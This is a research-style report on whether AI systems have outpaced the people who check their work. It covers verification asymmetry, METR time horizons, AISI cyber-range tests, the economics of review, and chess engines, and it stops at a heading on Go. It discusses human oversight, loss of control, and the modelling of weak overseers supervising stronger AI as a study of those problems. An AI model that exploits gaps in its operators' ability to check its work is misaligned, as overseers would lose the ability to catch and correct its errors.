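# Have AI Systems Outmatched the People Who Use Them? The Evidence on Checking AI Work, and What It Means for Loss of Control

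## What it means to be outmatched by a tool

An AI system outmatches its users when it does work beyond what they could do, follow or judge. Writers on AI disagree about how far this has already happened and whether it matters for safety. The most serious worry is that people who cannot judge a system's work will end up unable to correct or stop it. Writers disagree partly because "outmatched" covers several conditions. For example, someone who works far more slowly than a machine may still catch its mistakes, while someone else may be unable to catch them however much time they have.

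Jim VandeHei, who runs the news company Axios, made a sweeping version of the claim in December in *Post-Comprehensible AI* (2026). He wrote that AI now advances in fields so specialised that almost nobody can understand the progress or its implications, and that everyone else depends on "a small circle of AI insiders" to learn what is possible and what is dangerous.

VandeHei combines several different claims here. One is about speed, and he had already made it by itself in August in *The age of post-processable velocity* (2026), where he put his own "confident line of sight" at six weeks. Another is about understanding. A third is about checking, where he writes that only a sliver of mathematicians can check AI's most advanced proofs. The claim about insiders concerns who holds the knowledge. Quantum computing, which is on his list of breakthroughs, is hard to grasp because the physics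 is strange, whether or not AI is involved.

VandeHei's main example shows that the claims are distinct, because people knew a proof was right well before anyone could explain it. In November 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for 167 years. The proof is 17 million lines of code, and VandeHei reports that no human fully grasps how it works, but machines verified it in a day.

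VandeHei also cites the "encryption confusion" of the preceding days, when rumours spread that an AI company had secretly broken widely used codes. The public did depend on insiders while the rumours lasted, but mainly because the work was unpublished rather than because outsiders couldn't understand it. Anthropic then released four papers. By the next day, Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reported specialists' view that one paper described new ways for a future quantum computer to attack certain encryption standards, with no immediate threat to anything in use, and that the other three supported the security of that family of codes.

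### Five senses of the word

In this report, the *operator* is the person or team that sets an AI system to work and is responsible for the result. A system can outmatch its operator in at least five ways.

An operator is *outperformed* when the system does the task better than the operator could. A pocket calculator outperforms nearly everyone at long division. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability on a stated task. The task must be stated because the gap varies by task. For example, the same calculator can't work out which numbers to divide, but its operator can.

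An operator is *outpaced* when the system produces more, or acts faster, than the operator can review. Suppose the owner of a small shop lets a program answer her customers' emails overnight and finds 600 replies in the morning. She could judge any one of them, but she only has time to check thirty.

Being *unable to check* is worse, because the operator cannot tell a right output from a wrong one even with more time. A traveller might photograph a lease in a language he can't read and have his phone translate it into fluent English. He could study the translation all week and still not know whether it dropped a "not". Extra reviewers would solve the shop owner's problem, but they would help the traveller only if at least one of them could read the language.

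A *deskilled* operator has lost a skill, or never gained it, because the system does the work. A driver who has followed a satellite navigator for ten years may be unable to find her way across her own city when the navigator fails. Deskilling happens over time, and it can lead to the previous condition, because people often judge work with the same knowledge they once used to do it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this problem for automated industry in 1983.

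Finally, an operator may be *unable to assess the system*, meaning that the operator cannot learn from tests how it will behave in use. For example, a test drive on a dry road does not show a buyer how the car brakes on ice. An operator might be able to check everything the system has produced so far and still be unable to predict reliably what it will do under untested conditions.

A good tool normally outperforms its user at some task, which is usually why the user has it. A tower crane lifts loads that its driver could not budge, but the driver needs no strength to see where the load hangs, compare that with where the builders want it, and stop the hook. Where a wall hides the load, the site posts a signaller who can see it. With a crane ten times as strong, mistakes would do more damage, but the load would be no harder to see. How well a person can supervise a machine therefore depends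 less on the size of the capability gap than on whether judging the work takes the same ability as doing it.

### Producing an answer and checking one

Some mental work resembles the crane. Suppose someone wants to find two prime numbers (numbers divisible only by 1 and themselves) whose product is 8,051. Working by hand, they could try dividing by each prime in order, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. Twenty-two divisions would fail before 83 went in exactly, leaving 97. Checking the answer "83 and 97" takes much less work. Eighty times 97 is 7,760 and three times 97 is 291, which add up to 8,051. Dividing each factor by 2, 3, 5 and 7 leaves a remainder every time, which confirms that both are prime. This check works equally well whether the pair came from a professor, a computer or a lucky guess.

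The difference becomes enormous with larger numbers, and much of the internet's security rests on it. As Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) explains, the encryption method RSA builds each public key by multiplying two large secret primes, and working backward from the product is exceptionally hard. Cryptographers have long used a published set of such products as challenges. Stephen Weis's *RSA-896* (2026) prints one of them, 270 digits long, together with the two 135-digit primes that he found with Claude's help on 19 September. Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the search used idle graphics processors. A laptop can confirm the result in a small fraction of a second by multiplying the two primes. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The primes end in 919 and 489, which multiply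 to 449,391, so RSA-896 should end in 391, and it does.

The earlier record in Ivezic's title shows how little a checker needs to know about the method. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) records that on 3 September Eric Lu announced on the social network X that he had factored the 260-digit number RSA-260. His announcement, reproduced in *「RSA-260」ついに解けた* (岡田, 2026), gave a 130-digit number and the words "divides RSA-260". Anyone could check the claim by doing the division, even without knowing how Lu had found the number. Hall, in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, asked whether he could really have used just "good old pencil and paper". The people who claimed in November that AI had broken RSA could have proved it in the same way, by publishing the factors of RSA-2048, a number of the size in common use, which Ivezic places beyond the reach of today's ordinary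 computers.

The answer to a factoring problem is easy to check because the question defines exactly what a right answer is, and the answer comes with everything needed to test it. Other claims about the same number can be much harder to check. It takes a moment to confirm that two primes multiply to N, but there is no comparable test for the claim that nobody will ever find a fast way to factor N.

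Advice on long-term policy is even harder to check. Imagine that an AI system recommends raising the pension age by two years, saying this will keep the pension fund solvent until 2060 without increasing poverty among the old. A civil servant can check the sums, look up the population figures and see whether the argument contradicts itself. These checks will catch some bad advice, but two recommendations with opposite conclusions could both pass them. Waiting until 2060 would not show which was right, because wars, migration and changes in wages will also have affected the result, and nobody will be able to rerun the decades with the other policy. People would also have to agree on how much hardship for 66-year-old workers is acceptable to keep the fund solvent, and they can't settle that with a forecast. Ministers had the same problems with human advisers and coped, more or less, by comparing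 rival advisers and dismissing those with poor records. Both methods work badly when the adviser knows more than any of its rivals and its record takes thirty years to form.

The factoring example has an *independent check*, which the pension example lacks. An independent check tests an output without relying on the system that made it or requiring the operator to match that system's skill. The common practice of asking a chatbot whether it is sure of its answer doesn't qualify, because whatever caused an error in the answer may also affect the reassurance. Having an expert redo the work, also common, doesn't qualify either. It is a good check while the expert is at least as able as the system, but it weakens as the system's advantage grows. Multiplying the factors is an independent check, and so is loading a bridge with heavy trucks before opening it to traffic. Many checks fall in between.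 A second AI system from another company may catch the first one's mistakes, or it may share them if both learned from the same material.

Work can be checked independently without *comprehension*, the ability to explain unaided what the work does and why. The Riemann proof was checked this way. But an independent check requires someone to define beforehand what would count as right, precisely enough to test, and for a pension policy that may be most of the difficulty.

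### Two older warnings

The idea that people might fail to keep up with their own creations long predates modern AI. In his 1956 essay *Reflections on the H Bomb*, the Austrian philosopher Günther Anders argued that someone can grasp and repent killing one person but not a million, because nobody can picture a million deaths. The killer therefore feels less resistance to the larger crime. Anders concluded that we now "produce greater things than we can imagine or feel". In his book *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (in English, *The Obsolescence of the Human*), published the same year, he named this mismatch the Promethean gap, after the Titan who stole fire for mankind. In *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, Fuchs lists several forms of the gap, including those between doing and feeling and between knowledge and conscience.

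In the essay, Anders also called computers "electronic oracles", to which people hand over responsibility for their gravest decisions. He wrote that the machines can only weigh profits against losses, and that people who accept the result forget to ask whether the goal was right. None of them, he thought, would dare to mistrust the answer. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* applies this idea to chatbots and even spell checkers, to which people defer "almost automatically".

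Anders offered no measurements, and Fuchs notes that exaggeration was one of his philosophical methods. He reasoned from the hydrogen bomb, whose makers could test whether it worked. The gap he describes is between what people do and their ability to imagine the consequences, which differs from all five senses of "outmatched" above. An engineer with a feeble imagination might still be excellent at checking other people's calculations. The remark about oracles comes closer to those senses because it predicts that operators will stop checking even where they could. Only observing operators at work could confirm that prediction. Anders left open whether people might expand their imagination to match their power.

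In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, disputed the belief that people can always correct a machine because they made it. He granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build. But like a driver who reacts too slowly to avoid a wall, they may understand what the machine is doing only long after it has finished its task, when criticism is useless.

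Wiener added that people need to know when to stop a machine, as well as having the power to stop it. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but cannot stand, because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner was capable of understanding the problem, and would have seen it coming if he had checked the warehouse and the order book. Any check, even an independent one, must therefore finish while there is still time to act on it. Wiener wrote that when a machine works too fast for this and its actions are irrevocable, people had better be quite sure that they gave it the purpose they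 really wanted.

He also saw a slow version of the problem. Science and political history unfold over such long periods that one person sees only a small part of them and can only partly judge whether they serve that person's goals. The civil servant with the pension forecast is in that position.

Wiener's evidence was weaker than his argument. His best example was a checkers program that could beat the man who had programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training. From this he inferred that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. That is true if it means that the programmer could no longer foresee the moves. But although the program outperformed him, he could still follow every move on the board and end the game when he liked. Wiener's warning about speed does not depend on this example, and it is sound. If a machine acts irrevocably before people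 can gather the facts, they cannot correct it. But neither Wiener nor Anders could have shown which machines would act this way, or how often an operator with a good check and enough time would catch a machine's errors. The learning machines of 1960 played strong checkers and fair amateur chess, and they were still clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent.

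## Whether the gap between AI systems and their users is growing

People who say that AI is leaving its users behind usually point out that AI systems gain ability every few months, while human skill grows slowly. Companies also use AI to produce more work every year, but the hours people have to read it don't increase. Someone who reads 250 words a minute can read 120,000 words in eight hours. If both trends continue, operators will review a shrinking share of what their systems produce, and may understand less of what they do review.

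Most of the evidence shows how quickly AI systems come to outperform people. There is much less evidence on the separate question of whether operators are also increasingly outpaced, or unable to check the AI's work.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

The best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which expresses a model's ability as a length of time. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and is explained in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. To find out how long each task takes a person, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools to work through many steps with little human help, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped line that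 falls from near 100% success on short tasks towards zero on long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b), where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, T is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If T is four hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a sixteen-hour task.

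The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every task at the horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who knew only the horizon could not tell which of these groups a new task belonged to.

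AI systems' time horizons have grown fast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a horizon of under four minutes for the original GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It doubled every 131 days when only models since 2023 are counted, and every 89 days when only those since 2024 are.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a larger update that METR published in November, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) credits the news outlet The Information for the main results: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

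The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

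AI time horizons can double on schedule even when the underlying ability improves unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier for a model than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

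### When the test tasks run out

The method stops working when a model succeeds at almost every task, because there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In January 2026, METR's set of 228 tasks included only 31 that take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimated times for the other 26.

Claude Opus 4.6 was released soon afterwards. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That is more than a twelvefold range, so the test tasks could barely distinguish this model from one with a time horizon several times as long. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

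Longer tasks raise the limit on what can be measured, but timing people on them is expensive. Timing three people on a forty-hour task takes three working weeks of skilled labour, and the average excludes anyone who fails. The measurement therefore needs more human hours as models improve.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience when testing models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes a new range called Zero Energy, an imitation company network with no deliberate way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older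 GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

The conditions favoured the attacking models because AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, no defenders were responding, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Even so, one generation of models failed completely where the next succeeded every time, and within days, a test that had taken five months to build was too easy to be much use for ranking them. AISI could still easily tell whether a model had broken in.

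### A faster fall in pretraining loss

A third kind of evidence comes from inside OpenAI. Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. A model's *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

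These numbers are logarithms of *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each step. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

It is unclear how long the steep trend will last. The LessWrong forum commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep trend is mostly catch-up and should flatten once the backlog is used up. It would stay steep if the pace of research had changed lastingly. There is less than a year of data after the break in the trend, and it fits both explanations.

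A sevenfold change in the rate of loss does not mean that ability grows seven times as fast or as slowly. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. The difference was largely due to reinforcement learning.

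The discrepancy also appears in recent data. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a break in the trend of OpenAI's text-prediction loss but no matching break in two broad capability indexes. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use long outputs, such as written-out reasoning, a difference that text-prediction tests don't measure.

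### Cheap production and expensive checking

None of these measures includes a reviewer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by the economist Christian Catalini and his co-authors, compares the cost of having a machine do a piece of work with the cost of having a person verify it. The cost of machine work falls quickly as models and computers improve, while the cost of verification falls slowly because it depends on human time and on experience that takes years to acquire. As a result, firms can produce far more than they can afford to verify.

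If AI makes work cheaper to produce but not to check, firms have more reason to skip the check. Suppose a market report costs $1,000 to write and $200 to check. Skipping the check saves about 17% of the total. If AI cuts the writing cost to $10 and the check still costs $200, skipping it saves about 95%, and a firm that does so can charge a fraction of what its competitors charge. If the report is wrong, part of the damage falls on customers and others who had no say in the decision. So a firm may profit from unchecked work even when everyone would be better off if all firms checked.

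Catalini and his co-authors also describe a slower effect, in which using AI reduces the number of people who can check its work. A junior analyst learns to spot a bad report partly by writing a few hundred mediocre ones and having a senior colleague correct them. If firms give that work to AI, they save money now but have fewer capable reviewers in ten years. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, because the analysts it trains can leave for a rival.

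The claim about prices follows from simple arithmetic wherever checking needs people. The claim about juniors is a forecast that assumes doing the work is the only good way to learn to judge it, and that rising pay for scarce reviewers won't lead firms and universities to train more. Studies of automation and lost skill are relevant to the first assumption, but the second will take years to test.

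### How quickly the reviewed share can fall

Suppose an operator has just enough time to review all output today. If output then grows by a factor of g each year and review capacity grows by a factor of h, the share reviewed after t years is (h/g)^t.

If output triples and review capacity grows by 20% each year, the share is 1.2/3, or 40%, after one year and about 6% after three. By then people are reviewing 73% more work, but output has grown 27-fold. The shop owner could read only thirty of her 600 overnight replies, or 5%. In this model, the share falls to that level in a little over three years. The table shows how heavily the results depend on h when output triples yearly.

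| Yearly growth in review capacity | Share reviewed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 2 times | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| 2.7 times | 90% | 81% | 73% |

The growth factors here are illustrative. METR's tenfold yearly growth in time horizon would be the wrong value for g, which measures the quantity of work, because the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. The rapid growth in the code that AI companies produce is closer to g, though lines of code are a poor measure of work.

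The model also assumes that both rates stay constant, that every item takes equal effort to review, and that every item needs review. The last assumption is the weakest. A random sample of 400 items is enough to estimate an error rate to within about five percentage points, whether the full set has 10,000 items or a million. An operator who wants to know whether a system is generally reliable therefore doesn't need to review more items as output grows. But sampling is poor at finding rare disasters. If one output in 10,000 is disastrous, a sample of 400 has only about a 4% chance of including one. Operators can improve their odds by reviewing the riskiest items first, if they can recognise them.

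The formula doesn't account for the possibility that better systems also make fewer errors. Suppose reviewers catch all 100 errors in 1,000 outputs. Over the next two years, output triples annually while the error rate halves annually, giving 9,000 outputs with 225 errors. If reviewers read a random 16% of the outputs and catch every error in them, they find 36 errors and miss 189, up from none, even though each output is only a quarter as likely to be wrong. The total number of errors would have shrunk if the error rate had fallen by more than two-thirds each year.

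### Whether more able systems are harder to check

The formula covers operators who are outpaced. The more serious claim is that operators will become unable to check AI work. As the factoring example showed, this does not follow from rising AI ability alone. The traveller with the translated lease could not check even a mediocre translation. A better translator does not change his ability to check, and makes it less likely that he needs to.

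Greater ability can still make the remaining errors harder to find. Readers can often spot a poor translation by its broken grammar, but they don't have that clue when a fluent translation drops a "not." People also give stronger systems work that weaker ones couldn't attempt, including work that nobody yet knows how to check. How much harder checking becomes therefore depends on which abilities improve.

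Much of the growth in AI ability so far has come in areas where good checks exist. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can test the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. This is somewhat reassuring, because the automatic tests used to train a model can also help its operator check its work. It is less reassuring if ability gained on testable work carries over to work that is hard to test, and nobody yet knows how far it does.

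Automatic tests can also miss much of what matters. METR's *Notes* report that in March, software project maintainers judged that they would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests.

Better AI might close the gap by supplying better checking tools. A model can write tests for a program, look for flaws in another model's argument, or put a proof into a form that a computer can verify. Each of these raises h, and if h rises as fast as g, the reviewed share stops falling. This is the best general reply to the claim that the gap must grow, and the machine-checked Riemann proof shows that such tools can work even for an extremely difficult result.

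METR's November tests suggest that the reply is weaker outside such fields. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which are a form of checking, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two tasks can't settle the matter, and newer models may do better, but these results are early signs that AI's help with checking lags in the areas where people most need it.

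AI models' ability is uneven across other work too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capability index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a broader criticism by comparing the horizons OpenAI and Google observed in their own work with those projected for the same models from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. METR had not measured the projected horizons directly, so some of the difference may come from the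 projection. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs and that agents do worse on messy tasks.

Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that people are already outmatched across ordinary office work, but they are less reassuring about oversight. A system that often fails at messy work needs more checking than one that rarely fails, and messy work usually takes longest to check. So an operator may be more capable than the system and still let many of its errors through.

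### What a direct measure would need

Researchers could measure the checking gap directly by testing operators on outputs from real work whose errors are already known. They could establish the errors by planting them, paying several experts to examine the work at length, or waiting to see what happened. They would give the outputs to operators of a stated skill level, with their usual tools and time, and count how many serious errors the operators found and how often they rejected sound work. The second count is needed because an operator who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

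Some operators would then repeat the exercise with as much time as they wanted. Those who found most of the errors they had missed had been outpaced, while those who still missed them were unable to check the work. Repeating the study each year with new models and similar reviewers, both with and without AI help, would show whether the gap was growing and whether checking tools were closing it. The results could be plotted like METR's chart, with the length of the work on one axis and the share of serious errors caught on the other.

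Experiments in which a weaker judge supervises a stronger system already do part of this under controlled conditions. The list of known errors is the hardest part to extend to real work. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than the ones an AI system makes itself, and expert panels are reliable only while the experts can judge the work. For advice like the pension forecast, researchers may never have such a list.

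## Chess and Go engines

Chess is the clearest case of people being outperformed, because every game ends in a result that both players can see. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. No reigning champion had lost a match to a computer before (Internet Chess Club, 2025). Deep Blue relied on speed, calculating 200 million moves a second, but programs on ordinary computers soon caught up. World champions could still draw matches against them in 2002 and 2003, but in 2006 the champion Vladimir Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz in the last major match between a person and a machine.

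### How large the gap is

Players measure differences in strength with *Elo ratings*. A player's rating rises after scoring better than the system predicted, and falls after scoring worse. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. The predicted average score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Equal players have a D of 0 and an expected score of one half. Against an opponent rated 400 points higher, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10), or about nine points from a hundred games. At 800 points it is 1/(1 + 100), or about one point from a hundred games. Only the difference matters, so the formula makes the same prediction for a beginner facing a club player as for a master facing an engine, if the gap is equal. Researchers have since borrowed Elo gaps to model how well a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

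The highest rating any human chess player has reached is 2,882, by Magnus Carlsen in 2014. Stockfish, the leading chess engine, is rated above 3,500. The standard rating formula predicts that Carlsen at his best would score fewer than three points in a hundred games against Stockfish, but this is a rough estimate because engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines. The gap is wider in the board game Go. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185 and reports that no human has exceeded 3,900. For that 1,285-point gap, the formula predicts about one point for the human in 1,600 games.

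### When the human partner stopped helping

After his defeat, Kasparov proposed a form of chess in which each player consults an engine and then chooses the move. He played the first such match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. Between 2005 and 2008, people, engines and mixed teams, called centaurs, competed in eight "freestyle" tournaments. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently finished first, although the engines were already stronger than any person. So a person could still be useful to an engine that played better.

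According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the person in a human-computer chess team mostly decided which program to follow when several gave conflicting advice, rather than supplying better chess judgement. People could also save an engine time by ruling out sets of moves.

The teams' advantage was probably modest even then. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (Regan, 2013) used a later and stronger engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments and 849 by engines alone. The freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often the moves matched Stockfish's choice, but they did slightly worse than the engines when the ranking used the average size of errors. The error ranking slightly favored the engines, because many of their best performances came from matches with longer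 time limits.

The freestyle series ended in 2008, so its results do not cover the stronger engines that came later. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages* reports that the economist Tyler Cowen thought a person with a computer was generally better over a 90-minute game as of 2008, but that this was ceasing to be true.

Better evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the rules allow engines. Every finalist in its world championship is in effect a human-engine team. If the human still mattered, some finalists should be able to beat others. In the 28th final, 87% of the games were drawn. The winner, Leonardo Ljubicic, still attributed his success to having the patience to "feed the computer with more good ideas than your opponent" (The Washington Times, 2016).

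Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes a good idea that engines missed, from a game he played before he won the 32nd championship. A 2014 book recommended castling on move 21, as did the engines of the time, because it led to an endgame with an extra pawn. Edwards realised that his opponent could draw that endgame by blocking the position completely. He moved a rook instead, reached a different endgame and won. The engines could not search far enough ahead to distinguish the two endgames.

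Edwards says that this kind of opportunity almost vanished within about two years, when engines began to judge positions with neural networks. The 32nd final, which ran from 2020 to 2022, had 119 draws in 136 games (*32nd iccf wc statistics*). One player, who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. In the 120 games that did not involve him, The Spectator found only one ordinary win, by a player other than Edwards. Edwards took the title with two wins, one against the player who forfeited and one against someone who had apparently entered the wrong move. The next final was similar. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) counted 55 draws in November 2023 and the first nine wins a month later, after one of the finalists had died.

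These draws show that whatever finalists still contribute almost never changes a result, but they don't prove that people contribute nothing. Most experts believe that perfect chess ends in a draw, and if so, a slightly better team has no way to beat a nearly perfect one. Human help seems to have lost its value first in games lasting a few hours, and only around 2021 in games lasting months.

Shoresh and Loewenstein's experiment suggests why. They built simulated teams from Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur play, and Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a third program, the manager, chose which move to play. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish. When Maia and Leela were of similar strength, Maia alone averaged 0.40 points a game and Leela 0.35, but a team whose manager was trained only on game results averaged 0.54.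 With a very strong chess engine as manager, the team averaged only about 0.50, so knowing the partners' strengths and weaknesses apparently helped a manager more than knowing chess did.

The researchers then paired Maia with stronger and stronger versions of Leela. The gain shrank, and in the two most unequal teams neither manager did better than Leela alone. But an "oracle" manager, which could simulate how the game would continue against that opponent, still improved on Leela in every team. So Maia was still finding some moves better than Leela's, but the two managers that could be used in a real game couldn't identify them. A person working with a far stronger engine may be in the same position, though Maia is only a stand-in for a person and doesn't look ahead. Teams of doctors and programs may differ, since a doctor can examine the patient and the program usually can't.

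### What players can check

Anyone who knows the rules can independently verify a win. A beginner can look at the final position of a championship game and confirm that the king is under attack and has no escape.

Checking a single move in the middle of a game is much harder. A player who doubts an engine's move can try the obvious reply and see what the engine does next, which often exposes a trap. When seven or fewer pieces are left in a chess game, players can look up the exact result in tables that computers compiled by working through every possible position. In other positions, they can check the move with a second engine or wait for the end of the game. These checks may show that a move is good without showing why.

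Even the best players have this problem. Kasparov was so surprised by Deep Blue's play in the second game of their 1997 match that he accused IBM's team of cheating, a charge he maintained for nearly 20 years, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites the program's estimate that a human player had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it.

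An engine's move may not always have a reason that people would recognise. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) searched a grandmaster-level neural network for human ideas such as control of the centre. They could detect these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength.

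### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn ideas that only AlphaZero had. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its network represents each position as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers represented a concept as another list, v, which they used to measure how strongly that concept is present in a position.

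To find a concept, the researchers compared a sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose with sequences it considered but rejected. They then looked for the simplest v for which v·z was at least as high at every step of the chosen sequence as at the same step of the rejected ones. For example, if AlphaZero chose a sequence because it made the pieces more active, a v that measures activity would meet this condition.

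Most of the candidate concepts were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet use it could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. They also required the concept to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the second removed 27.1% of the rest.

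Four grandmasters, who have all held world championship titles, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, by one to five puzzles each.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn push left the enemy king slightly exposed, which later let White give up the queen and still come out ahead. A strong player can follow this explanation once someone has worked it out, but almost nobody would have found the move.

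The experiment shows that some of the machine's knowledge can be taught, but not how much. The researchers selected concepts for being teachable and had no comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles. They acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Answers were counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's, so the scores measure agreement with the program rather than comprehension. The researchers also warn that their descriptions of the concepts may be incomplete.

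### How Go players improved

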